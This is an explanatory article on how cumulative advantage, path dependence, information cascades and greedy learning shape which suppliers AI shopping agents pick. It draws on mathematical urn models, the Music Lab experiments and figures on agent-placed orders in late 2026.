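# Cumulative advantage when AI agents choose among competing suppliers

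## How early success feeds on itself, and how an AI agent picks a supplier

Cumulative advantage is a process in which past success raises the chance of further success, so that early differences grow. It can arise wherever people choose partly based on what others chose before them, and researchers have studied it in scientific careers, citations and music downloads. AI agents, programs that use a large language model to carry out multi-step tasks, now face the same kind of choice because they have begun to pick suppliers for people and firms. A supplier here can be a shop, a contractor, a freight carrier or a software package. An agent rarely has direct evidence of how good each supplier is, so it relies on the transaction record, which is the stored data on past purchases, including sales counts, ratings, reviews and the buyer's own order history. Each new order adds to the record that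 later agents use.

Suppose two firms, A and B, sell identical packing tape at the same price on one online marketplace, and both deliver on time. Neither has sold anything yet, so the first buyer's agent has no reason to prefer either and picks A more or less at random. The marketplace then shows "1 sold" on A's page. A second agent compares the two listings, which now differ only in this count, and also picks A. If every later agent chooses the seller with more sales, A ends up with the whole market because the first agent happened to pick it. B was equally likely to be picked first and would then have taken the whole market instead. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that the final outcome depends on the accidental order of early events.

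By the thousandth order, A's count reflects only one judgment, which was a guess, although it looks like a thousand separate judgments in A's favour. B has no orders and therefore no reviews, so later agents have no evidence that its tape is just as good. This is the cold start problem, in which a supplier needs a record to win orders but can only build that record by winning them. The agents in the example use greedy selection, which means always choosing the option with the best record so far. This produces lock-in, so B could improve its tape and still sell none. Actual buyers are less rigid. Some would try B out of curiosity or because A's delivery slot did not suit them, and with enough such buyers A's lead might stop growing or even shrink. The market's eventual outcome depends on how steeply a supplier's chance of winning the next order rises with its order count.

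The idea of cumulative advantage comes from the sociology of science. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work, especially when the two write a paper together or make the same discovery independently. The effect is named after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew: "For unto every one that hath shall be given." Twenty years later, *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* described cumulative advantage more generally, as a process in which initial advantages bring further ones and the gap between haves and have-nots widens until countervailing processes dampen it. Merton also acknowledged there that Zuckerman should have been named as co-author of the 1968 paper. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price had already put the idea into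 mathematical form in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), which made a paper's chance of a new citation proportional to its past successes. That rule alone would leave an uncited paper uncited forever, so Price counted publication as the first success. A new supplier also starts with no past successes, and it can remain without any unless somebody gives it a similar head start.

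### What an agent does when it buys

An agent that buys something goes through roughly five steps. It retrieves a set of candidates, reads their attributes, ranks them, places the order and records the result. Past transactions can affect this process through the platform's ranking, the displayed ratings and counts, the agent's memory of its own orders, and its model's training data.

Suppose a small firm asks its agent to order 200 shipping boxes. The agent searches a marketplace, which returns perhaps twenty of several thousand listings, in an order that may depend on past sales and ratings. A box maker outside those twenty cannot win on price or quality, because the agent never sees either. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a similar limit, in which AI agents recommended songs. Each agent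 first picked four titles out of 48 and then read the lyrics of only those four. In the versions with feedback, the agent saw at both stages how many earlier agents had recommended each song. Popularity could therefore affect both whether an agent read a song's lyrics and whether it then recommended the song.

The agent then reads the listings that came back, which show each supplier's past record through a star rating, a line such as "4,000 sold" or a bestseller badge. Information on how many others chose an option is called a popularity signal. A star rating is somewhat different because it reports what buyers thought of the boxes, but the number of ratings behind the average is also a popularity signal. An agent has decent reasons to look at that number, since an average over 4,000 orders is better evidence than an average over three, at least if the 4,000 buyers had different experiences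 to report. But if agents across the market all cautiously choose the supplier with more orders, the one with three orders gets no more.

Ratings and sales counts reinforce early success only when buyers use them to infer quality they cannot observe, or when buyers follow the crowd for some other reason. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a shopping agent that selects the product with the highest true utility for the consumer. An agent that knew this utility would have no use for sales counts, so a supplier's early luck could not accumulate.

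Guo and colleagues also distinguish assistance, in which the AI draws up a shortlist and the consumer chooses from it, from delegation, in which the agent chooses and the consumer only approves the purchase. One of their examples of delegation is Meta's assistant Muse, which can research products and buy them with the user's consent. Agent-mediated selection means delegation, where an AI agent chooses a supplier on behalf of a person or firm. Assistance can also feed the loop, because a supplier left off the shortlist gets no order from it.

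After a delivery, the marketplace records another sale and perhaps a new rating. The agent may also keep its own record of the supplier, the price and whether the delivery came on time, and next month it may use that record to reorder without searching. Such habits in individual agents do not by themselves concentrate the market. If a thousand firms each stay with whichever of two equal suppliers they happened to try first, every firm buys from only one supplier, but each supplier still gets close to half the market.

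The records an agent can use depend in part on who provides the agent. LaMontagne reports in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* that MIT researchers distinguish "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors, from agents that users bring themselves. A platform's agent can draw on the platform's internal data but may favour the platform's interests. A user's agent can carry the buyer's preferences and history from shop to shop, but shops may not let it in. In March 2026, for example, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon.

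Training data can influence an agent's choice before it searches for suppliers. Developers train language models on huge collections of text, in which well-known suppliers appear more often than obscure ones. An agent that needs a software library for handling payments may name one without searching. Today's orders can't change a model that has already finished training. They can affect only later models, through the reviews, forum threads and code they leave behind, so this feedback loop is slow and operates only across generations of models.

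### Three causes that look alike in sales figures

Imagine that one carrier receives 70 percent of all the shipments that agents book in a year. The carrier may really be better, with fewer late deliveries or lower prices. Or the agents may have a shared preference: they run on similar models or prompts and lean the same way without ever having seen one another's choices, perhaps because the carrier's name was common in the training text or its listing is easy to parse. Or the carrier may have had some early luck that the record then multiplied. Only this multiplication of past success is cumulative advantage. (A platform that steered its own agents towards its own services would add yet another cause, and that one needs no history either.)

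When orders concentrate on one supplier, there is more reason to suspect shared preference as the cause if the buyers are AI agents than if they are people. Suppose one supplier's box costs a cent less than its rivals' and every agent applies the rule "buy the cheapest that fits". Every order goes to that supplier, even though no agent has looked at how many earlier buyers chose it.

Telling the causes apart requires changing the market. If the platform hides all counts and rankings, an advantage that rests on quality or shared preference survives, while one that rests on feedback from the display fades or never forms. Salganik, Dodds and Watts used this contrast in an online music market called Music Lab, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They measured a song's quality by its share of downloads when nobody could see what others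 had downloaded, and they noted that this measure reflects both the song's own characteristics and the participants' existing preferences. When the buyers are AI agents, "intrinsic appeal" is a better name for the measure, since it would also include a model's quirks. Hiding the counts therefore isolates feedback but does not separate quality from shared preference. That requires something more, such as an independent measure of quality like the rate of damaged parcels, or a second population of agents that runs on a different model.

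A large lead over nearly equal rivals does not prove feedback either. Salganik and colleagues cite an older explanation from economics, the "superstar" effect, in which small differences in quality lead to large differences in success. This would make the market very unequal, but the same product would win every time, so hits should be predictable. They saw this as the theory's weakness, because experts in music, books and film are notoriously bad at predicting hits.

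A better carrier will often get the early bookings because it is better, and feedback then enlarges its partly earned lead. The better carrier wins, but perhaps by far more than its service justifies.

### Measuring inequality and unpredictability

Inequality is how unevenly success is spread across suppliers within one market. Unpredictability is how much a supplier's share varies between reruns of the same market, with the same suppliers, the same kind of buyers and all counts reset to zero.

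For inequality there are two common measures. Write S for the number of suppliers and mᵢ for the market share of supplier i, as a fraction of 1. The Gini coefficient adds up the differences in share between all pairs of suppliers and scales the result:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / 2S

It is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when one supplier out of very many has everything. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squared shares:

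H = m₁² + m₂² + … + m_S²

It runs from 1/S, when S suppliers have equal shares, to 1 for a monopoly. Competition authorities usually compute it from percentages, which multiplies the figure by 10,000.

Salganik and colleagues introduced a measure of unpredictability, U, which Hashemi and colleagues adopted for AI agents. U is the absolute difference between a supplier's shares in two reruns, averaged over all possible pairs of reruns and then over all suppliers. Eight reruns give 28 pairs, while two give only one.

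Three invented markets, each with suppliers A, B and C and two reruns, show how the measures behave.

| Market | Shares in rerun 1 (A, B, C) | Shares in rerun 2 (A, B, C) | Gini, each rerun | Herfindahl-Hirschman, each rerun | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same leader both times | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Leader and last place swap | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
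| Small lead that changes hands | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.07 |

In the market with the same leader both times, the differences in share between the three pairs of suppliers are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 1.0. The double sum counts each pair twice, so the Gini coefficient is 2.0 divided by 6, or 0.33. The squares of the shares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46. No share changes between the reruns, so U is zero. This market is unequal but predictable, as one would expect if A were better or if all the agents shared a preference for it.

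When the leading and last-place suppliers swap shares, the Gini coefficient and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index don't change, because neither depends on which supplier holds which share. But A's and C's shares each change by 0.5 while B's stays the same, an average change of 0.33. Averaged over the two reruns, the suppliers hold nearly equal shares of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, although the market looks lopsided in each run. An analyst with sales figures from only one run could not tell this case from the case with a stable leader. Experiments that rerun a market matter so much because real markets normally provide only one history.

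When a small lead goes to different suppliers in different reruns, there is little inequality but some unpredictability (U). A high U, however, requires unequal shares in at least some reruns, because shares that stay near one third in every rerun can't differ much between reruns.

The maximum value of U is 2/S, which is 0.67 for three suppliers but only about 0.04 for 48 songs, so values from markets of different sizes are not directly comparable. Chance also makes finite reruns differ a little, so Salganik and colleagues computed a baseline. They split the participants who had seen no counts into two random groups, compared the shares, and averaged over 1,000 such splits. Hashemi and colleagues did the same with their AI agents and got a baseline close to zero for each of the 13 models they tested. Because agents that cannot see one another's choices produce steady shares, a high U among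 agents that can see them is hard to attribute to noise.

A low U does not rule out feedback, however. If the better supplier nearly always gets the early orders, feedback enlarges the same lead in every rerun and U stays small. In that case, the sign of feedback is a higher Gini coefficient when the counts are displayed than when they are hidden.

### How much buying agents did in late 2026

By the end of 2026, people had delegated only a very small share of their shopping to AI agents, though that share was growing fast. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) relays figures that the payment company Stripe gave to the New York Times. Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. That equals about five cents for every $100 of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that it had processed over the same weekend in 2025.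 Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, called agent shopping "a three-month-old technology".

The growth figures come from similar sources. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday*, reports from Stripe's data that spending through agents on Black Friday was 95 percent higher than a week earlier, and that one in three people who shopped through an agent that day had never done so before. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a running tally by Forter, which screens online orders for merchants, put agent-placed orders from November 26 to 30 at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. Forter counts only orders that an agent completes, not those from shoppers who click through from a chatbot. It does not publish what share of all orders these make up, but such a large multiple suggests that the starting number was tiny.

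According to figures cited in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026), 54 percent of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23 percent trusted it to handle transactions for them.

In Forter's data for the week of November 23, 80 percent of agent orders went through the store's own web pages, up from 15 percent in early September. These agents browse and fill in forms as a human shopper would, so they can encounter the badges and review counts that stores display for people. Many different agents can now pay for things. Stripe's wallet Link alone served about 200 in October, according to Konrad (2026) in *Data*. On Forter's network, however, three agents, not all of them Link users, placed 90 percent of agent orders in the last full week of November: Muse 53 percent, Grok 19 percent and ChatGPT 18 percent. The squares of these shares sum to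 about 0.35, close to the 0.33 of a market split equally among three firms. If all copies of Muse tend to favour the same brand, that tendency affects about half of the network's agent orders before any feedback begins.

Both companies count checkouts, so an agent that installs a free software package does not show up in their figures at all.

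## What mathematical models predict

Whether an early lead grows, holds or fades depends on how buyers use suppliers' past records when they choose. Mathematicians and economists have studied three such rules in depth. Buyers may simply favour whichever supplier has sold more (reinforcement). They may treat other people's purchases as clues to quality (information cascades). Or they may judge suppliers only by how well past orders turned out (greedy learning). Any of these rules can leave a market with the worse supplier, but under quite different conditions.

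### Reinforcement

*A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) describes the basic reinforcement model, the Pólya urn. An urn starts with one red and one black ball, and somebody repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The urn becomes a model of a market if suppliers A and B start with one sale each and every new buyer picks a supplier with a probability equal to its share of all sales so far.

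The first new buyer is equally likely to pick either supplier, since each starts with one sale. If that buyer picks A, then A leads by two sales to one, and the next buyer picks A with probability 2/3. After two new orders, A holds three, two or one of the four sales, each with probability 1/3. In general, after n new orders, all n + 1 possible splits are equally likely. Any particular sequence in which A gets k of the n orders has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, whatever order the sales come in. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the probability that A gets k orders is the product of the two expressions, 1/(n + 1).

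As orders accumulate, A's share changes less and less and settles at a value equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It settles above 0.75 in a quarter of reruns and below 0.25 in another quarter, so the leader ends with at least 75 percent of sales in half of all reruns. Unpredictability, U, averages 1/3, even though the two suppliers are identical.

Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, notes that a process without feedback can produce the same sequences of orders with the same probabilities. In this other process, a single preference for A is set at random at the outset, and every buyer then follows it independently, without looking at earlier orders. So even a complete order-by-order history is not enough to tell whether A's share came from feedback or from a shared preference.

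The early orders matter most. If A and B start with ten sales each instead of one, the leader ends with 75 percent or more of sales in fewer than 2 percent of reruns. Catching up gets harder with time. A supplier with 4 of the first 10 sales has a 25 percent chance of ending up ahead, but one with 40 of the first 100 has about a 2 percent chance. Oliveira and Spencer proved in *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* that this chance shrinks exponentially with the number of sales already made, for this rule and a wide range of others.

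Now suppose one buyer in ten ignores past sales and tosses a coin, while the other nine choose in proportion to sales as before. Both suppliers' shares then approach one half in every rerun. Pemantle reports a similar result for an urn devised by Bernard Friedman and remarks that many people find it counterintuitive. Even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, the two colours' shares approach one half. But the correction is very slow. By the rate in Franchini's review, total sales must grow about a thousandfold to halve a lead in market share when one buyer in ten tosses a coin. With one in a hundred, they must grow by a factor of about 10³⁰. The correction may therefore never become visible in a real market.

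### Stronger and weaker responses to sales

Buyers need not respond in proportion to sales. Let a and b be the two suppliers' sales, and let the probability of choosing A depend on those sales raised to a power r:

P(A) = aʳ / (aʳ + bʳ)

When r = 0, buyers ignore the record. When r = 1, the model is the Pólya urn. When r is very large, the model comes close to the packing-tape example, where every buyer picks the supplier with more sales.

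If A has 60 of the first 100 sales and r = 0.5, the next buyer picks A with probability 0.55. This is below A's current share, so the share falls on average. With r = 2, the probability is 0.69 and the share tends to rise. Hill, Lane and Sudderth generalized this comparison by plotting a supplier's chance of winning the next order against its current share. The share tends to grow where the curve lies above the diagonal and shrink where it lies below. The market settles where the curve passes from above the diagonal to below it. This happens only at an even split when r is below 1, but when r is above 1, the even split is unstable and one supplier takes the whole market.

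Under other rules, one supplier can keep a lead without taking the whole market. In one of Franchini's examples, each buyer consults three earlier buyers at random, then picks the supplier most of them chose with probability p and the other supplier otherwise. If p is at most 5/6, the market ends in an even split. At p = 0.9, one supplier ends up with about 85% of the market, and either supplier can be the leader.

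The proof that Oliveira and Spencer use also explains why the border lies at r = 1. In it, each supplier waits a random time for its next sale, independently of its rival, and the wait after n sales averages 1/nʳ. The order of sales then has the same probabilities as in the original model. If r = 2, the average waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64, so a supplier would make infinitely many sales in a finite time. The first supplier to do so makes every sale from some point on, because its rival has made only finitely many sales by then. If r = 1, the average waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up without limit, so both suppliers keep making sales. *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) shows that, under more general feedback too, monopoly occurs exactly when the sum of the average waits is finite.

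If r = 2 and both suppliers start with one sale, the supplier that wins the first order also wins every later order in 54 percent of runs. Oliveira writes in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* that when r is above 1, a supplier with more than half of the sales at a late stage will most likely keep its lead.

Weaker feedback can still produce a permanent leader. If r is between 1/2 and 1, the suppliers' shares even out, but one supplier eventually stays ahead permanently, with a lead that becomes negligible as a percentage of total sales. The lead keeps switching between suppliers only if r is 1/2 or less. A marketplace that awards a "bestseller" badge by rank could therefore give it permanently to one of two suppliers with almost equal sales, and the badge might then strengthen the feedback.

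### Arthur's increasing returns

Economists know lock-in mainly through W. Brian Arthur's work. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that when technologies improve as more people adopt them, chance events can lock an economy into one that is not necessarily the best. An earlier version of the argument, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), uses a simple model with two technologies, A and B, and two equally common types of buyer who arrive in random order. One type naturally prefers A and the other B.

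Suppose one type of buyer prefers technology A and the other prefers B, each by 5.5 points, and every sale makes a technology one point more valuable to all later buyers. At first each type buys its favourite, so A's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each buyer. Once either technology leads by six, its extra six points outweigh the other type's preference, and everyone buys it from then on. One technology eventually reaches that lead, after 36 buyers on average.

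The model predicts that the two technologies will share the market instead if adoption makes a technology less attractive, because a large lead for A then drives even A's natural customers to B. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out.

Lock-in can happen without luck. Arthur also considers identical buyers choosing between A, which is slightly better at the start, and B, which would improve faster with use. The first buyer picks A, which makes A still better, so nobody ever tries B. This outcome is predictable but can be inefficient.

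In Arthur's model, later adopters benefit from a product's popularity. This describes software fairly well, since more users bring more bug reports and tutorials, but it poorly describes packing tape, which doesn't improve as more people buy it.

### When the better supplier wins

*Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (2015) adds quality to the power rule. Past sales affect which product a buyer tries, and the product's quality, q, is the probability that the buyer then purchases it. A product's chance of making the next sale is therefore proportional to q × (past sales)^r. For r below 1, market shares settle in proportion to q^(1/(1 − r)).

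Suppose supplier A has a quality of 0.6 and supplier B has 0.5. Both start with one sale.

| Power r | Final shares if A and B were equally good | Final shares with qualities 0.6 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 : 50 | 55 : 45 |
| 0.5 | 50 : 50 | 59 : 41 |
| 0.9 | 50 : 50 | 86 : 14 |
| 1 | any split, all equally likely | A takes all |
| 2 | one takes all, each equally likely | one takes all; it is B in 41 percent of reruns |

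For r below 1, the effect of early luck fades and the better supplier, A, always ends up ahead, by more than its quality advantage alone would produce. At r = 0.9, a 20 percent advantage in quality gives A six times the share of its rival, B. For r = 2, the market has a tipping point where A's share is about 45 percent. A tends to pull ahead above that point, and B tends to pull ahead below it. Early luck often decides which side the market ends up on, so A's higher quality raises its chance of leading only from 50 to 59 percent.

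The result for r = 1 takes a long time to appear. The clock method shows that B is still ahead in roughly 23 percent of reruns after 1,000 orders, and in about 7 percent after a million. Someone looking at the market at either point could easily mistake B's lead for lock-in.

Position on the page also affects which supplier wins. *Popularity Signals* includes a visibility factor that multiplies quality, so at r = 1 the winner is the supplier with the highest product of the two. If a platform gives B a fixed slot that is twice as visible as A's, B ends up with the whole market despite its lower quality. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) therefore favours ranking products by quality, which leads the best one to win. Ranking by popularity makes the market less predictable, because it strengthens a signal that buyers already respond to. But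 a platform must know the quality of products to rank by it, and it usually has little information about a new supplier.

### Information cascades

The urn models do not explain why buyers follow sales. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed that buyers may follow sales even if they care only about quality and reason without error.

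In the model, one of two suppliers, A or B, is better, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Each buyer gets a private hint, which points to the better supplier with probability p. Buyers choose one after another, and each sees all earlier buyers' choices but not their hints. A buyer who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

Let p be 0.6. Buyer 1 has only the hint and follows it. Buyer 2 can infer that hint from the purchase. If buyer 2's own hint agrees, the choice is easy, and if it disagrees, the two hints cancel and buyer 2 tosses a coin. Now suppose that both have bought A and buyer 3's hint points to B. Buyer 3 compares how likely all this would be in each case:

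- If A is better, buyer 1's hint points to A with probability 0.6. Buyer 2 buys A with probability 0.8, which is 0.6 for a hint in A's favour plus half of 0.4 for the coin toss. Buyer 3's hint points to B with probability 0.4. The product is 0.192.
- If B is better, the corresponding probabilities are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6. The product is 0.168.

A is therefore the better supplier with probability 0.192/(0.192 + 0.168), or 53 percent, so buyer 3 rationally buys A despite the hint. Buyer 3 would have bought A with either hint, so buyer 4 learns nothing from this purchase. Buyer 4 is in the same position as buyer 3 and also buys A, as does every later buyer. This is an information cascade, in which buyers' choices no longer depend on their private information.

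With the same numbers, the crowd settles on the wrong supplier in 37 percent of cases. If A is better, the first two buyers both choose A with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and both choose B with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. In the remaining 24 percent of cases they split, their choices cancel, and the next two buyers start over. The crowd therefore settles on A in 0.48/(0.48 + 0.28) = 63 percent of cases. The paper's general formula for the probability of a correct cascade, p(p + 1)/(2(1 − p + p²)), also gives 0.96/1.52 = 0.63. After ten buyers, a cascade has begun in more than 99.9 percent of cases.

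A buyer who ignored everybody else would be right 60 percent of the time, so watching the crowd adds only about three percentage points. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) compares this with a market in which buyers can also see all earlier hints. In that market, the evidence keeps growing and buyers eventually settle on the better supplier. When buyers can't see earlier hints, more accurate hints reduce the error, but the crowd still ends up wrong in 14 percent of cases even if each hint is right 80 percent of the time.

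A better-informed first buyer can make the market less accurate. Suppose buyer 1's hint is right 61 percent of the time, everyone else's is right 60 percent of the time, and everybody knows this. When their hints disagree, buyer 2 copies buyer 1 instead of tossing a coin, and every later buyer also copies buyer 1. Every choice then follows buyer 1's hint, so the market is right 61 percent of the time, instead of the 63 percent it would reach if all hints were right 60 percent of the time.

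Cascades are also fragile, because buyers can work out that a thousand matching purchases may rest on the hints of the first two buyers. If somebody publishes one independent test in favour of B, even one no more accurate than a single buyer's hint, the next buyer whose own hint favours B will buy B. In the urn with r above 1, by contrast, every sale makes the lead harder to overturn. The fragility of cascades depends on buyers understanding how the crowd formed. An agent that mistook 1,000 sales for 1,000 separate judgments would hardly react to one test.

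Cascades can arise because a purchase shows which supplier a buyer chose but not how strong the buyer's evidence was. If buyers could adjust their choice by small degrees, each choice would normally reveal a little of the hint behind it. Abhijit Banerjee's model, also from 1992, is an exception because only one option in its continuous range yields any return, so copying an earlier buyer can still be better than trying something slightly different.

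Pooling hints also improves accuracy only if the hints differ between buyers. If the buyers are copies of one language model reading the same listing, their hints are mostly the same, so the crowd is hardly more accurate than a single copy, even if every hint is public.

### Greedy learning

Reviews that show how earlier purchases turned out don't always solve this problem. Buyers can abandon the better supplier even if they see every past outcome and don't copy anyone.

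Suppose an established supplier delivers on time in 50 percent of cases, and everybody knows this from long experience. A newcomer delivers on time in 60 percent of cases, but nobody knows this. Buyers start from a uniform prior, meaning they consider every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely for the newcomer. After s successes and f failures, they estimate its success rate as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). Every buyer chooses the supplier with the higher estimated rate, or the newcomer in a tie, so buyers choose the newcomer unless its failures outnumber its successes.

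The newcomer therefore gets every order until its failures exceed its successes. Buyers then return to the established supplier, so the newcomer produces no new outcomes and the estimate stays below one half forever.

How likely this is can be worked out as a case of gambler's ruin, the classic problem of whether a gambler with a limited stake eventually goes broke. Call the probability h. The first order fails with probability 0.4, and buyers drop the newcomer at once. With probability 0.6 it succeeds, and the newcomer is one success ahead. To be dropped, it must now lose that lead and then fall one further behind. Each of these two steps down has the same probability h as the original one, so:

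h = 0.4 + 0.6h²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. Since the newcomer succeeds more often than it fails, it has some chance of never falling behind, so h cannot be 1 and must be 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. In two markets out of three, buyers permanently abandon the newcomer, even though it is the better supplier. They usually do so early. In 40 percent of all markets they abandon it after one order, and in about half they abandon it within three.

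The result also depends on the tie rule. If ties went to the established supplier, the newcomer would face a cold start problem. Nobody would ever try it, because its estimate before the first order is exactly one half.

If buyers were more patient and waited until failures outnumbered successes by five, they would abandon this newcomer in only (2/3)⁵, or 13 percent, of markets. But a bad newcomer that delivers only 40 percent of orders on time would then receive 25 orders on average before buyers dropped it, instead of five.

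Buyers can settle on the worse supplier even when they are uncertain about both. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes the simplest such case, in which buyers have tried each of two options once. If the better option failed and the worse one succeeded, buyers who always choose the option with the higher observed success rate stay with the worse one forever. With true success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, this happens in 20 percent of markets (0.4 × 0.5).

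Starting with more than one trial of each option does not solve the problem quickly. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studied two options that each start with N known outcomes. It found that when the two are close in quality, the chance that no later buyer ever picks the better one is at least of the order of 1/√N. Making the initial record a hundred times longer lowers this minimum only tenfold.

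Marking down options with few recorded outcomes does not help either. An agent does this when it prefers a supplier with 4,000 ratings to one with three, and Banihashem and colleagues obtained the same minimum for buyers who behave this way. Optimism about such options does help, and a small fraction of optimistic buyers can be enough, because all buyers can use the outcomes of the optimists' orders. Exploration algorithms apply this idea deliberately.

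Greedy buyers can do well in some markets. Banihashem and colleagues cite earlier results in which differences between buyers take the place of exploration. If some buyers need overnight delivery and others need refrigeration, their orders spread across suppliers and produce evidence about all of them. These results require strong assumptions, including ones that let buyers apply one another's experience to their own case. Other studies they cite find that buyers lose little by settling early when very many options are nearly as good as the best, though a supplier they never try still gets no orders.

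### What the models leave open

The models predict anything from an even split to monopoly, depending on how strongly buyers respond to the record, and that strength can only be measured from real choices. Borghesi and Bouchaud, in *Of Songs and Men*, tried to estimate it for people. In their model, outcomes in a large population become unpredictable only when the strength of imitation exceeds a critical value of about 0.29. Fitting the model to the Music Lab data, they estimated a strength of 0.17 when the website showed download counts without ranking the songs by them, and 0.30, almost exactly the critical value, when it also ranked them. A change in page layout might therefore be enough to make the same people's collective choices unpredictable. The strength may differ by model and prompt for AI agents, though Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*,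 report that language-model agents choosing between two helpers often committed early, sometimes to the worse one.

Most of these models also assume that a supplier can fill any number of orders at an unchanged price. A popular carrier eventually runs out of trucks and must then raise prices, deliver late or turn customers away. Its idle rival can cut prices to win the orders it needs to build a track record. Both effects work like Arthur's diminishing returns and could keep a market divided among suppliers even when buyers respond strongly to past sales. They would be much weaker for software, since a package can serve another user at almost no cost and many packages are already free.

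## Experiments that rerun the same market with people

Sales figures from a single history cannot show whether a hit was bound to succeed. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, illustrate this with the first Harry Potter book, which eight publishers turned down before it sold millions of copies. The publishers may have misjudged a book that readers were always going to love, or the book may have been lucky. To test this, someone would have to return the world to the day of publication and let it run again several times. If the book became a hit every time, its success came from the book, but if it flopped in some of the runs, luck played a part.

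Researchers can't rerun a real market such as the book trade, so they build a small one, make several copies, called "worlds", and send each arriving visitor to one of them at random. All worlds start with the same products and no sales, and receive the same mix of visitors. If their outcomes differ more than chance alone would explain, the cause must be how later visitors responded to earlier ones. Each world needs hundreds of participants, so the method became practical only when experiments moved to the web.

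### The Music Lab

Salganik and colleagues ran their Music Lab website from October 2004 to March 2005. Most of its 14,341 participants came from a site popular with American teenagers. Each participant saw a menu of 48 songs by obscure bands and could play as many as they liked. They rated each song they played from one to five stars and could then download it for free. The researchers had excluded bands that toured widely, and neither a college-radio DJ nor a music editor recognized any band or song on the list. Participants' own reports of which bands they knew were less reliable, since 14 percent said they had heard of Peter on Fire, a band the researchers had invented.

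The website assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent world, which showed no download counts. It assigned a tenth to each of eight influence worlds, where a number beside each song showed how many earlier participants in the same world had downloaded it. Each influence world had about 700 participants, none of whom knew that other worlds existed.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, with different page layouts. In the grid experiment, the songs appeared in three columns, in an order shuffled for each participant. In the ranked-list experiment, they appeared in a single column. In the influence worlds, the most downloaded song was at the top, while in the independent world the order was shuffled.

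The table compares the two experiments. The listening rates and Gini coefficients come from Salganik and Watts. The winners' shares come from Ormerod and Glass's *Predictability in an 'Unpredictable' Artificial Cultural Market* (2009). The correlations come from Hashemi and colleagues, who recomputed the human data as a benchmark for their version with AI agents.

| | Shuffled grid | Ranked list |
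|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7,149 | 7,192 |
| Chance of playing the most popular song, counts shown | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of playing a song of middling popularity, counts shown | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient, counts hidden | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient, counts shown (eight worlds) | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Winning song's share of downloads, counts hidden | 4.9% | 3.6% |
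| Winning song's share, counts shown (eight worlds) | 5.4% to 9.7% | 12.8% to 19.3% |
| Correlation between songs' shares with counts shown and hidden | 0.74 | 0.56 |

Showing the counts made all 16 influence worlds more unequal than their independent worlds. Ranking the songs by those counts had a larger effect than only displaying the counts. Even the most equal ranked-list world was more unequal than the most unequal grid world, and Salganik and Watts compare the average difference to the gap in income inequality between France and Peru. The winning song in a typical ranked-list world got about seven times the 2.1 percent share that an equal split among 48 songs would give.

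Unpredictability also rose. In both experiments, a song's share differed more between two influence worlds than between two random halves of the independent world. Unpredictability was about 50 percent higher with the ranked list than with the grid, but this comparison is less certain because a difference that large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time.

In the ranked influence worlds, popular songs had both high counts and good positions, so it is hard to say how much of the ranked list's extra effect came from the counts themselves. People tend to pick what is near the top of a list, and Hashemi and colleagues found this tendency even among the Music Lab participants who saw the single column in random order with no counts. Hogg and Lerman later separated the effects of position and social influence in their own experiment and found that position mattered twice as much. A platform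 that hides its suppliers' counts but keeps its ranking would remove only part of the feedback.

### How far success followed appeal

Salganik and colleagues found that the most appealing songs never did very badly and the least appealing never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Market share was hardest to predict for the most appealing songs, which might take a fifth of the market or only a small part of it. Unappealing songs were fairly sure to fail.

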